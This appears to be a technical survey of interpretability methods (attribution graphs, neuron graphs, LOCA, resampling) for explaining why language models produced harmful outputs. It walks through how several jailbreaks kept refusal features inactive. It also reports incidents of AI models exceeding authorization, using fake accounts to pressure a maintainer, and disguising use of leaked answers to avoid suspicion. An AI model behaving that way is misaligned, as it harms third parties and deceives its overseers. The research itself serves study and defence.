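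Stronger controls reduced the graph's advantage. In another experiment, the researchers tried to make FLUX.1 draw objects in unusual colors, such as a white stop sign. They always suppressed a feature for red, together with three others:

| How the researchers chose the other three features | Requested color | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
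| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's features did better on color than features that are often active together, but the difference was not statistically significant. The graph's features did destroy the object less often. Without this comparison, the 82.1% would have looked like much stronger support for the graph.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses graphs to find where a change to a model's factual knowledge took effect. As controls, it compares its chosen nodes with the most influential nodes, the most active nodes and random nodes, and repeats the test at different strengths.

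For a harmful output, the most informative controls are features that have the same influence as the chosen features and come from similar layers and tokens, but are not part of the proposed explanation. Because their influence is equal, removing the controls may change the harmful token's logit just as much, so the test should compare the effects on features between the intervention and the output. For example, if the explanation is that a fictional framing kept the refusal features inactive, removing the fiction features should activate the refusal features, and removing the controls should not.

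### A test plan for one harmful output

The plan below continues this example. The proposed explanation is that features for fiction inhibited features for harmful requests, so the refusal features stayed inactive and the model began with "Certainly". Researchers have run similar interventions on jailbroken outputs.

1. Write down the predictions before running anything. They should name the features, tokens, range of layers and multipliers, and include results that would count against the explanation:

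| Intervention in the original model | Prediction | Result that would count against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Set the fiction features to zero | refusal features become active, and "Certainly" loses ground to a refusal | only the harmful-request features respond |
| Set the control features to zero | refusal features stay inactive | refusal features respond just as much |
| Remove the fiction features with attention free | the effect has the same direction and a similar size | the effect disappears, reverses or becomes several times larger |

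2. Start with zero ablation, using constrained patching and frozen attention. An increase in the harmful-request features is nearly guaranteed, so the refusal features and the logits provide the real test.
3. If the effect is weak, increase the strength in steps, for example to −1, −2 and −5, and do the same for the controls. Report every step, not just the first one that worked. An effect that appears at zero and grows steadily is much better evidence than one that appears suddenly at −5.
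4. If the effect is still weak, look for backup paths. Remove the fiction features together with any other strong path to "Certainly", and compare the result with removing each path separately.
5. Repeat the main test with free attention, then sample full replies. A lower probability for "Certainly" is not enough if the model goes on to comply with a different opening.
6. Build both a PLT graph and a CLT graph of the same token, if both kinds of transcoder exist for the model. If one graph contains a step that the other lacks, test that step directly.

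Suppose the PLT graph shows fiction features acting on refusal features through the harmful-request features, while the CLT graph shows a direct effect. The investigator can remove the fiction features while holding the MLP outputs at the intermediate layers fixed, so that the harmful-request features cannot pass the change on. If the refusal features still respond, the original model has a direct route, as the CLT graph shows. If they respond only when those outputs can change, the CLT has skipped a step that the original model uses.

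## Harmful outputs that have been traced, and how much was explained

The most detailed trace of a harmful output comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied a jailbreak that partly worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The user hides the name of a weapon in the first letters of several ordinary words, then asks the model to put the letters together and explain how to make the weapon. The model writes the weapon's name and one sentence of instructions, then continues with "However" and declines to give details. When the user asks directly, the model refuses from the first word.

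Lindsey and colleagues traced the direct refusal as a baseline. In the graph for its opening "I", the weapon's name activates features for the weapon, which combine with the word "make" to activate features for making it. Those activate features for dangerous requests, which combine with features for a user's request in a conversation to activate the refusal features. The refusal features then promote "I". Comparing the jailbreak with this chain shows where the chain fails in the jailbreak.

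### Spelling the hidden word

In the graph for the weapon's name, the model assembles the word from separate parts. Features for each cover word help activate features that promote its first letter. These groups work in parallel, and each raises the probability of the output on its own. The graph contains no step before the output where the letters combine into a representation of the weapon, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model could not recognize the request as harmful until it had written the word.

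One group of letter features surprised the researchers by not raising the correct output at all. This fits how the model behaves, since it nearly always gets the first three letters right but misspells the end of the word about 10% of the time. The graph doesn't explain why that group behaves differently from the others.

Because the transcoder may lack the relevant feature, the researchers also checked the activations of features related to refusal. At the start of the assistant's turn, two of these features were active at only about 2% of their level in the direct request. This check doesn't rely on the graph's edges, but it covers only the features that the transcoder learned.

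### Starting to comply

Once the weapon's name is in the text, the model no longer has to work it out from initials. But instead of refusing, it began a sentence about how to make the weapon. The graphs for this phrase traced its tokens mainly to copying, repetition and grammar, with no strong path toward a refusal. They could not show why the refusal features stayed inactive, so Lindsey and colleagues compared feature activations with those in the direct request:

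| Position in the jailbreak | Features | Activation compared with the direct request |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the assistant's turn | two features related to harmful requests or refusals | about 2% |
| Start of the assistant's turn | a less specific feature, often related to refusals | 30% |
| The weapon's name, as first spelled out | two features that may relate to harmful requests or refusals | about 30% and 10% |
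| The weapon's name in the model's next sentence | two features for making the weapon | about 80% |

The researchers hypothesize that the model represented the weapon and a request for instructions separately, and connected them only when its own sentence put "make" next to the weapon's name. When the request is direct, this connection leads to the refusal. In the jailbreak, attention heads apparently failed to combine the two pieces of information in time.

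To test the hypothesis, the researchers took a feature for making the weapon and activated it on the spelled-out word, at 10 times the strength it reached later in the reply. This activated features for harmful requests, and the model could then refuse immediately. As a control, they activated other early-layer features that respond to the weapon's name in more general contexts. This could raise the probability of refusing from almost zero to 6%, but no strength they tried made refusal the most likely outcome.

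The control makes this fairly good evidence that the model was missing the idea of making the weapon, not just the idea of the weapon. However, the strength was far above normal, and the refusal appeared only when the researchers let attention patterns change. The experiment shows what would have triggered a refusal, but not why the attention heads failed to supply it.

After the model had written that it was about to explain how to make the weapon, it had only about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal that began with "I". One word later, about 30% of sampled continuations still avoided giving real instructions. Once the model had named the first ingredient, it was very likely to keep listing ingredients until the end of the sentence or clause. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to grammar and consistency with the earlier text. These figures come from the model's output probabilities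 and did not require an attribution graph.

The model was also likely to refuse at this point if the user changed the cover words slightly, so the explanation may not carry over even to close variants of the prompt.

### Turning to refusal

The graph for "However" shows features for harmful requests combining with features for the start of a new sentence. The harmful-request features get their input from features for making the weapon, which are active on the model's own earlier words. Another group of refusal features lowers the logit of "However" because it promotes a direct refusal starting with "I". According to this graph, the tendency to refuse was already present, and starting a new sentence allowed it to affect the output.

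Lindsey and colleagues tested the new-sentence features by setting them to zero, and the result depended on how they treated attention:

| New-sentence features | Attention patterns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | normal | "However", then a refusal to give details |
| Set to zero | frozen | mostly a direct refusal, without "However" |
| Set to zero | recomputed | the model continues to comply |

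The new-sentence features seem to affect only how the model words its refusal when attention is frozen, but the refusal itself depends on them when attention is recomputed. The key step therefore runs through attention patterns, and the graph leaves it out. An investigator who tested these features only with frozen attention would have badly underestimated their importance.

When the researchers changed the prompt to make sentence breaks less likely in the reply, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective. This also supports the idea that starting a new sentence helps the model refuse, but it doesn't show how the attention heads use the new sentence.

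### Two disguised requests that the model refused

The jailbreak's cover words were ordinary English, which probably made it easier to trace. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the disguised malware request described earlier, but error nodes hid the steps between the scrambled words and the refusal. The graph doesn't show whether the model decoded the request or reacted to the strange spelling.

Anthropic's April 2025 update describes a third disguise, a prompt that spells out the weapon's name with spaces between the letters. The researchers had expected the model's behavior to fall between its responses to the direct request and the successful jailbreak. The model refused, and its graph at first looked much like the one for the direct request, but it contained no features specifically for making the weapon, and the word "make" had little influence.

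This suggested that replacing "make" with "detect" would not change the reply. The researchers tried it, and the model refused this harmless question too, wrongly implying that the user wanted to create the weapon. It also refused another harmless question that spelled the weapon's name the same way. The graph had led the researchers to behavior they had not known about, and they could confirm it without looking inside the model.

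The cause of the refusal remained unclear. A feature for the weapon fed several features for harmful requests, but it was even more active on a harmless question that the model answered. When the researchers set that feature aside and traced the harmful-request features further back, they found mostly error nodes. They speculate that the spacing resembled jailbreaks from the model's safety training, but found no feature to support this.

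They had more success with a later token, the verb that misstated what the user wanted. According to its graph, the model combined the weapon with a tendency to name something it would refuse to do. Suppressing the features for naming the weapon made the rest of the sentence describe a different activity that the model refuses to help with. Suppressing the refusal features made the sentence describe the user's question correctly. Both tests used a multiplier of −10, so they support the direction of the effects but provide little evidence of their normal size.

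This case also shows how much can depend on feature labels. Judging by the public example texts, some features in the graph seemed specific to making the weapon. Using a different dataset and their own test prompts, the researchers found that one of these features was more active on an unrelated username containing the word than on a direct request for instructions. Someone who relied on the public examples would have concluded that the model refused because it recognized a request to make the weapon, which is the opposite of what the researchers found.

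### Jailbreaks of Llama-2

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, a July 2026 paper by Wagle and colleagues, covers more attacks in much less depth. It tested 30 jailbreak prompts on the open model Llama-2-7B-chat and paired each with a harmless prompt. Four attacks succeeded. For each of these, the researchers found the features that were active under the attack but not on the harmless prompt, and set the three most active ones to zero. The model still did not refuse in any of the four cases.

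Wagle and colleagues suggest that successful attacks spread their effects over many features, so that removing a few isn't enough. The experiment is a weak test of this explanation, though it may be true. The three features accounted for only about 15% of the activation of the newly active features. The researchers chose them by how active they were, not by their influence on the output, and acknowledge that a very active feature may have little effect. The main graphs also covered only the first 6 of the model's 32 layers, so they could not show any important features in the other 26.

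The paper's measurements of the transcoders raise a more basic problem. On 10 samples, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's predictions and the substitute's was:

| Substitute for the original model | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Transcoders with error nodes | 0.0014 |
| Transcoders without error nodes | 46.96 |

Wagle and colleagues interpret this as proof that a faithful graph needs error nodes. But error nodes guarantee a match however poor the transcoders are, so 0.0014 shows only that the correction worked. The same applies to the 99.2% agreement on the most likely token that the paper reports.

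The KL divergence without error nodes, 46.96, shows how well the transcoders do on their own. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$. The transcoders did far worse than that. If the original model were certain of its next token, a divergence of 46.96 would mean that the substitute model gave that token a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-21}$. Nearly all of the agreement with the original came from the error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

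One likely reason is that the transcoders were small. Each had 4,096 features, equal to the number of dimensions in Llama-2-7B's residual stream and little more than a third of the 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer. Transcoders normally have many more features than the model has dimensions. For example, the ByteDance CLT for a Qwen model of similar size has about 33,000 features per layer.

The results by layer are also much worse than the paper's text suggests. It states that the transcoders explain over 98% of the variance in every layer, but in its own table this is true of only 4 of the 32 layers. These are the figures for the six layers in the main graphs:

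| Layer | Variance explained | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 100.0% | 179.4 |
| 2 | 82.5% | 8.5 |
| 3 | 21.2% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 89.5% | 5.4 |
| 5 | 44.0% | 3.5 |

The paper's main positive finding, from six-layer graphs, is a correlation of 0.46 between an attack's success and path rerouting. Path rerouting is how much the strength of the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph changes under the attack. When the researchers extended the graphs to 16 layers, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute the drop to poor transcoders in the middle layers and still trust the six-layer result. However, edges in these graphs connect only neighboring layers, so every path from layer 0 to layer 5 must pass through layer 3, where the transcoder explains about a fifth of the variance.

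Across the 30 prompt pairs, the six-layer and 16-layer versions of the measure were almost uncorrelated (−0.06). On another 500 pairs, where the harmless and harmful prompts had unrelated topics, path rerouting was always exactly zero because the two graphs shared no paths. The edges also stay at a single token position, so these graphs cannot show how a word in the request affects a later token. They explain little about any of the four harmful replies.

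### Harmful and sensitive prompts on small open models

Zenity Labs' *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* and its appendix provide something the Llama-2 study lacks: replacement and completeness scores for individual graphs. Zenity sells security products for AI agents, and the posts are openly exploratory. Their author chose the examples from many graphs because they suggested interesting directions for research, and does not claim to draw definitive conclusions. The five graphs had these scores before pruning:

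| Kind of prompt | Model | Reply | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, with claimed authorization | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | partly complied | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Phishing email | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | refused | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| The same phishing request with a few extra words | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | complied | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Politically sensitive question inside a document | Qwen3, 4 billion | partly refused | 0.45 | 0.87 |
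| Deceptive email to obtain a password | Gemma-2, 2 billion | complied | 0.60 | 0.87 |

Error nodes supplied only 13% to 21% of the input to the important nodes, but in four of the five graphs most of the influence on the output could not be traced back to the prompt. The graphs for Gemma-2 and the larger Qwen3 model had the same completeness scores but very different replacement scores. If the software used the formulas given earlier, the average path was about 3.1 steps long for Gemma-2 and 4.2 for Qwen3, so errors had more chances to enter the Qwen3 graph. The posts give no scores for harmless prompts on the same models, so it is unclear whether harmful prompts are harder to trace.

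Zenity Labs found that some graphs split into two parts, one containing features for the words of the prompt and the other containing features that promoted the output, with no clear path between them. Such a graph can show what the model received and what it was about to write without explaining how one led to the other.

The graph for the partly successful cyberattack request contained a path from the "I" in an earlier refusal, through several features, to the "I" that opened the new reply. One feature in the middle of this path was one that nobody could interpret. Doubling its activation made the model refuse outright. Amplifying the earlier features for "I" had a weaker effect, and amplifying them too much made the output unintelligible. The middle feature received input from two of those earlier features, but much more from error nodes.

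Zenity Labs therefore warns that the feature may only correlate with the true path, which could run through the error nodes. A feature might be active whenever a concept the transcoder missed is present, and might push later layers in a similar direction. Amplifying it would then produce a refusal, even if the missed concept caused nearly all of the refusal when the feature was at normal strength. Setting the feature to zero would be more informative, because removing a feature that merely accompanies the real cause should have little effect.

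The two phishing requests differ only in a few words about the format of the answer, so they are a good test of whether a graph can explain why a model complied. In the refused version, suppressing a feature that promotes "I" changed the most likely first token from "I" to "Certainly", and the model then complied. Zenity Labs concludes that this feature caused the refusal, but the feature mostly reflects the model's choice of "I", so suppressing it reveals little about why the model refuses.

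Suppressing the feature for expressions of regret, which is one step further back, had the same effect and is stronger evidence. Other tests showed that a feature's attribution does not reliably predict its importance. Suppressing one feature with a strong contribution did not change the reply, and two other features changed it only when suppressed together.

In the version that succeeded, the extra words mainly activated features for lists and bullet points. Suppressing those features did not bring back the refusal. The experiments found several features that could change the model's reply, but did not explain why these few words changed it.

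The Gemma-2 graph contained features for cyberattacks and illegal activity even though the model complied. In the Haiku jailbreak, by contrast, features for harmful requests were mostly inactive when the reply began. Some jailbreaks may therefore prevent a model from recognizing harm, while others let it recognize harm but stop that recognition from causing a refusal. The Gemma-2 graph alone can't establish this, because Zenity Labs did not trace a causal chain from those features to the reply.

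### Outputs with a known or suspected cause

Lindsey and colleagues also traced undesirable outputs from the model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. In one, the model answered a question about law schools and then told the user to call emergency services if they ever witnessed a crime. From that point in the reply, 42% of samples gave this advice and 56% encouraged the user to vote, another of the model's quirks. After the researchers inhibited the features related to reward-model flaws, the figures fell to 6% and 0% in 50 samples.

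Another quirk was recommending chocolate in unsuitable recipes. When asked for a soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for the reward model's flaws contributed only weakly to this answer. Stronger paths ran directly from ordinary cooking features to "chocolate", perhaps because training had also made the response a habit. Suppressing the flaw-related features still changed the answer to "vegetables". An investigator seeing only this result could easily have concluded that the hidden goal was the main cause.

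In a third case, a user gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation it could not do, along with a suggested answer. The model wrote out steps that seemed to confirm the suggestion. The graph showed that the model had worked backward from the suggested answer to choose an intermediate value, and inhibition experiments largely supported this. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the model's written reasoning changed to match it. The graph did not show why the model used the suggestion, and that may again have depended on attention.

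The researchers knew about the flawed training before they examined the first model, and they expected the suggested answer to influence the second. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their experiments on written reasoning therefore don't simulate a harder audit, where investigators have no strong expectations. Investigating many incidents would be more like that harder audit.

### How often tracing succeeds

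Published case studies overrepresent graphs that worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, although they say this is hard to quantify. Their paper presents only successes, and even in those cases the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model did.

The figure of a quarter depends on which prompts the researchers chose and on their own judgment of what counted as satisfying, so it isn't the probability that a graph will explain a given incident. The researchers could also drop a prompt that produced an unreadable graph and try another, while an investigator has to work with the prompt that caused the harm, which may be long or oddly written. But an investigator can spend far longer on one prompt than researchers looking for good examples.

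Refusals are easier to study in large numbers. Lindsey and colleagues built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and ranked the features by average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and they fell into several loose groups. An investigator could use such a list to decide which missing features to look for after a harmful reply from the same model, but it would not show which of them should have been active in that case.

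Lindsey and colleagues also warn against relying on the method for safety audits, because it would quite possibly miss the computation that matters. They write that a failure to find problems should only slightly reduce concern about a model. To see why, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that an audit finds such a mechanism a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a dangerous mechanism is still

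$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.75}{0.20 \times 0.75 + 0.80} \approx 16\%$$

### Investigations of real incidents in 2026

The cases above come from researchers' own experiments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during security tests. The investigators mainly read the models' actions and written reasoning. They also questioned the models afterward and reran parts of the transcripts. The summary says they used "interpretability analyses of model activations" as well, but does not mention attribution graphs.

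The internal evidence contributed little to the conclusions. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic reports that the internal evidence weakly suggested a mismatch between what the model wrote and its internal state. In another incident, the internal evidence weakly suggested that an unreleased research model had rationalized what it saw so it could continue its task.

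Stronger evidence came from resampling, or editing the transcript at some point and running the model again from there. When the investigators made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company it correctly believed to be real, proceeded much less often after the investigators added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

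These experiments can show how the model would have behaved if it had seen different evidence, which an attribution graph of the original transcript cannot. They also suit runs as long as the ones in these incidents, which each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An investigator could combine the methods by resampling to find a decisive step and then tracing a token at that step. This would require transcoders for the model, and the graph would still treat the earlier reasoning as input.

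In the assessment, Anthropic also corrected its July conclusion that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When the investigators showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the same tool results without the surrounding transcript, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system.

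Another investigation had to explain why runs differed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the most severe case, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project, using fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. A graph of one token from one of these runs could help explain that step, but not why the other 34 runs went differently.

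Investigators can also examine features without tracing the connections between them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the model accidentally saw answers it was not supposed to use. The model submitted a leaked value but widened its stated margin of error so that the answer would look less suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did this. This suggests that the model represented the deception as it acted, but the activations alone don't show that those features caused the choice.

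## Tracing an output without a trained replacement model

Many models have no transcoders, and existing ones may approximate the model poorly on the text of an incident. An investigator who has the model's weights can instead build a graph from the model's own neurons, or edit its internal representations until it refuses. Neither method approximates the MLP layers, so neither has reconstruction error.

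### A graph made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, developed the neuron-tracing algorithm that *ADAG* uses. The original model runs as usual, with no parts swapped. The algorithm simplifies only the backward pass, the calculation that works back from an output to find how much each earlier value affected it. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the text up to the target token and record the activation of every MLP neuron.
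2. Choose what to explain. The default is the sum of the five highest logits, but for an incident the harmful token or a contrast is better.
3. Work backward from the target, holding attention weights, normalization factors and the nonlinear part of each neuron at their recorded values.
4. Score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the effect of one unit of activation on the target. Keep those that score at least 0.5% of the target's value.
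5. Calculate the edges between the remaining neurons in the same way, but block routes through the MLP layers in between, so that each edge shows a direct effect.

The 0.5% threshold needs adjusting for a contrastive target. If the five highest logits add up to 80, the cutoff is 0.4. For a difference of 2 between two logits, the cutoff would be 0.01, which could include a very large number of neurons.

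Step 3 needs one more rule. Llama and many other recent models use gated MLP layers, in which a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input, $g$ and $u$:

$$a = \sigma(g) \cdot g \cdot u$$

Here $\sigma(g)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that scales the activation, and the algorithm holds it fixed. If $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, $\sigma(g)$ is 0.88 and the activation is 5.28. An ordinary gradient attributes the full 5.28 to the inputs behind $g$ and another 5.28 to the inputs behind $u$. The algorithm halves both amounts so that they add up to 5.28.

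Halving can understate a neuron's effect. If one earlier neuron supplies all of $g$ and another supplies all of $u$, each gets a credit of 2.64, although removing either would reduce the later neuron's output to zero. The rule guarantees that the contributions at each layer add up exactly to the target, so this agreement is no more evidence for the graph than the matching output of a local replacement model.

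### How many neurons a behavior needs

Arora and colleagues tested the method on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They set every neuron outside a chosen group to its average activation, left attention running normally, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form survived. If $m$ is the logit difference between the two forms, their faithfulness score is

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{group}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

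where $m_{\text{none}}$ is the difference with every neuron at its average. A group of about 200 neurons scored close to 1, out of roughly 459,000 at each token position. They chose the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences per task and tested them on 40 others, so the result describes a task and not one output.

Earlier work had found much larger neuron circuits, partly because it used the MLP layers' outputs to the residual stream instead of the activations of their neurons. Circuits made of those outputs needed about 100 times as many nodes. The simplified backward pass also chose better neurons than the usual attribution method, and it needed one pass instead of ten. With both changes, neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

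The connections were less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness, which is too many to read. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the algorithm found 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand because those neurons appeared on every dataset. An investigator who does the same should list the excluded neurons, since one of them could still matter in an incident.

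In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) asked how often small groups of neurons do the same job across many prompts. They used 10 million prompts to find groups of up to 128 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on another 10 million. A group counted as explaining a layer's contribution if the prediction changed when the group was removed and stayed the same when nearly all the layer's other neurons were removed instead. Groups met this standard for at least one layer on 10.3% of the test prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. On 3.3% of prompts, one group explained at least 12 layers.

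About 86% of the explained prompts that Shilov and colleagues classified involved common phrases, suppressed tokens, formatting or grammar, and only 2.9% involved retrieval or computation. The prompts came mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, so the results are weak evidence about refusals. The 10.3% figure is not an upper limit for tracing a single output, because the study looked only for groups that recur, and only at the last token position.

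Their results also include an example of backup paths. In one group, six neurons make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". With the rest of those layers mostly switched off, removing any one of the six left the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original prediction at 0.06 to 0.07. Removing all six raised it to 4.56.

### What neurons solve and what they leave open

A neuron graph has no error nodes, so its replacement and completeness scores before pruning don't measure its quality. A better check is to repeat the faithfulness test on the incident, by setting the neurons outside the graph to their average activations and seeing whether the harmful token is still more likely than the refusing one. Using the chat model's own neurons also avoids the mismatch that arises when a transcoder comes from the base model.

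Neuron graphs, like transcoder graphs, don't explain why the model attended where it did or why refusal signals stayed inactive. They also approximate each neuron by holding its soft switch fixed, so an edge can be wrong if removing the cause would flip the switch. As with a transcoder graph, the investigator has to test the important links by intervening on the model.

Neurons are also harder to interpret. Arora and colleagues found a neuron that, in addition problems, had influence mainly when the sum ended in 7. Its automatic description was about years ending in 7 in texts on US presidents and history. This description would hardly help anyone understand the addition, though it isn't wrong. *ADAG* found that beyond the first few layers, the eight preceding tokens are increasingly insufficient to explain why a neuron is active, so short example texts can leave out the cause.

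Setting neurons to zero can change an answer, whereas transcoder features often have to be set to negative multiples of their original values. For the Dallas prompt, *ADAG* removed a group of neurons related to Dallas and Texas, which lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. Removing most of the other groups had little effect.

Neuron tracing needs no training and runs quickly. *ADAG* traced 10,000 short addition prompts in about six hours on four processors, or roughly nine processor-seconds per prompt. It also worked on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, for which *circuit-tracer* lists no transcoders.

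### Why transcoders beat neurons in Anthropic's tests

Ameisen and colleagues reported that both CLTs and PLTs substantially outperformed neurons. This seems to contradict these results, but they used neurons differently, setting every neuron with an activation below some threshold to zero. For the graph comparisons, they chose a threshold at which the remaining neurons were about as interpretable as the features of their smallest transcoders. The comparison therefore measured how much of the computation remains when only interpretable neurons are kept.

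Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on the output, regardless of activation. A neuron with an activation of 0.3 that adds 4 to the target per unit of activation contributes 1.2, while one with an activation of 5 that adds 0.01 per unit contributes 0.05. A threshold on activation would keep the second neuron and drop the first. Arora and colleagues' circuits also had an easier task, since they only had to preserve the difference between two verb forms, while Anthropic's thresholded neurons had to reproduce next-token predictions on varied text.

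Both findings can be true if a few hundred neurons can account for a narrow behavior but are harder to interpret than transcoder features. Arora and colleagues object that Anthropic never tested its tracing algorithm on the full set of neurons. Their own comparison is also incomplete, because it used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues say that neurons can replace transcoders in their method and still give useful insights. Neither paper compares the two kinds of graph on the same harmful output.

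### A test on harmful medical advice

*ADAG* includes one test on harmful outputs, using a jailbreak that sometimes gets dangerous medical advice from Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers traced more than 150 variants of the prompt, each from the last token before the reply, and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then strengthened or removed one group at a time on the base prompt and sampled 50 replies for each change. On the unchanged model, 28% of replies were harmful. With the published changes, the rate ranged from 0% to 90%, so some of the groups affect the outcome.

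The 28% comes from *ADAG*'s automated judge. The team that discovered the jailbreak used a different judge and reported 5.5%, so only comparisons within the experiment are meaningful. Some changes also damaged the replies, and in one condition about a fifth were incoherent.

The results give a good reason not to rely on correlations. Removing either of two groups eliminated the harmful replies, even though both groups had more influence on the variants that produced fewer of them. That correlation suggests that the groups protect against the jailbreak, as does the automatic label of one, which described it as deflecting requests toward medication safety. *ADAG* suggests that one of the two handles instruction-following in general, in which case the model would stop complying when it is removed, but for reasons unrelated to safety.

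The test found groups that matter across many versions of a prompt, but it didn't trace a single harmful reply step by step. An investigator could use the same design by writing variants of the incident's prompt, but would be explaining why the replies to those variants differ, which may not be why the original prompt produced a harmful reply.

### Restoring a refusal inside the model

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) try to explain a jailbreak without a graph by looking for a small set of internal changes that would have made the model refuse. Their method, LOCA, needs the successful jailbreak and a plain version of the same request that the model refuses. It compares the model's residual stream activations on the two prompts at one layer, along directions from a sparse autoencoder. Each direction has example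 texts that suggest what it represents.

For a token with representation $h_j$ in the jailbreak and a matched token with representation $h_o$ in the refused request, one change along a direction $v$ of length 1 is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_j + \left(v^T (h_o - h_j)\right) v$$

This sets the jailbreak's value along $v$ to the refused request's value and changes nothing else. LOCA estimates which token and direction to change to bring the model's first-token probabilities closest to those of the refusal. It makes that change in the original model, recalculates the estimates and repeats. The autoencoder supplies only the directions and never replaces the representation, so its reconstruction error does not enter the model.

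On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 6 to 8 changes in an early layer were enough on average to restore the refusal. Larger and smaller Gemma models and a Qwen model needed about 9 to 12, often at later layers. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted for the comparison, usually failed even after 20 changes. These methods average effects over all tokens and choose every change at once, so they don't account for how one change alters the value of the next. LOCA takes about seven seconds to make 20 changes.

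In one case, a role-play prompt had gotten the Llama model to help with a weapons offense. Two changes at a middle layer restored the refusal. One strengthened a direction that is active on harmful requests, and the other weakened a direction that is active after requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak suppressed the model's recognition of harm and made the request resemble a harmless programming question. At an early layer, restoring the refusal took five changes, which were harder to interpret. The last one strengthened a direction associated with harmless questions, which is the opposite of the expected change.

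LOCA avoids both of the main gaps in a standard attribution graph. The refused request supplies the signals that were missing from the jailbreak, and later attention layers can respond to each change. But a change that restores a refusal doesn't necessarily reverse what the jailbreak did. Strengthening a direction for harmful requests just before the reply might produce a refusal no matter which earlier step had failed. To check for this, the investigator can apply the same changes to a harmless request in the same format. If the model also refuses that request, the changes trigger refusals generally and explain little about the incident.

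Kumar and Ahuja's own checks point to other limits:

- Matching the tokens of the two requests at random worked about as well as matching them by position or similarity. The changes may therefore supply something common to most tokens of a refused request, and not the counterpart of a particular word.
- The method judges refusal by the first token. In 10% of the Llama pairs, the refusal and the harmful reply began with the same word, which leaves LOCA almost nothing to correct.
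- LOCA picks the best next change each time, which does not guarantee the smallest possible set.

### Choosing a method

With no access to the weights, none of these methods will work, and the investigator has to resample from edited transcripts, as Anthropic did for its 2026 incidents. With access, the choice depends on what is available and what the investigator wants to know:

| | Transcoder graph | Neuron graph | LOCA | Resampling |
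|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | weights | weights | weights | ability to run the model on edited text |
| Trained parts | transcoders for every MLP layer | none | a sparse autoencoder for at least one layer | none |
| Other requirements | a good match on the incident's text | descriptions of neurons | a version of the request that the model refuses | a way to classify many replies |
| Main use of time | naming and grouping features | naming and grouping neurons | interpreting a few directions | generating replies |
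| Question | by what steps did the model produce this token? | the same | which internal changes would have led to a refusal? | which text changed the outcome? |

LOCA is a good start if time is short and the incident is a jailbreak, because it yields a handful of tokens and directions to examine. Resampling is better for a false statement or a reckless action by an agent, because there may be no refused version to compare with, and Kumar and Ahuja tested only jailbreaks.

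Transcoders are the better choice for finding the steps if the replacement model, without corrections, still gives the harmful token most of its original probability. Otherwise, neurons are better. If there is enough time, building both graphs for the same token is worthwhile, because a step that appears in both is unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoder's training.
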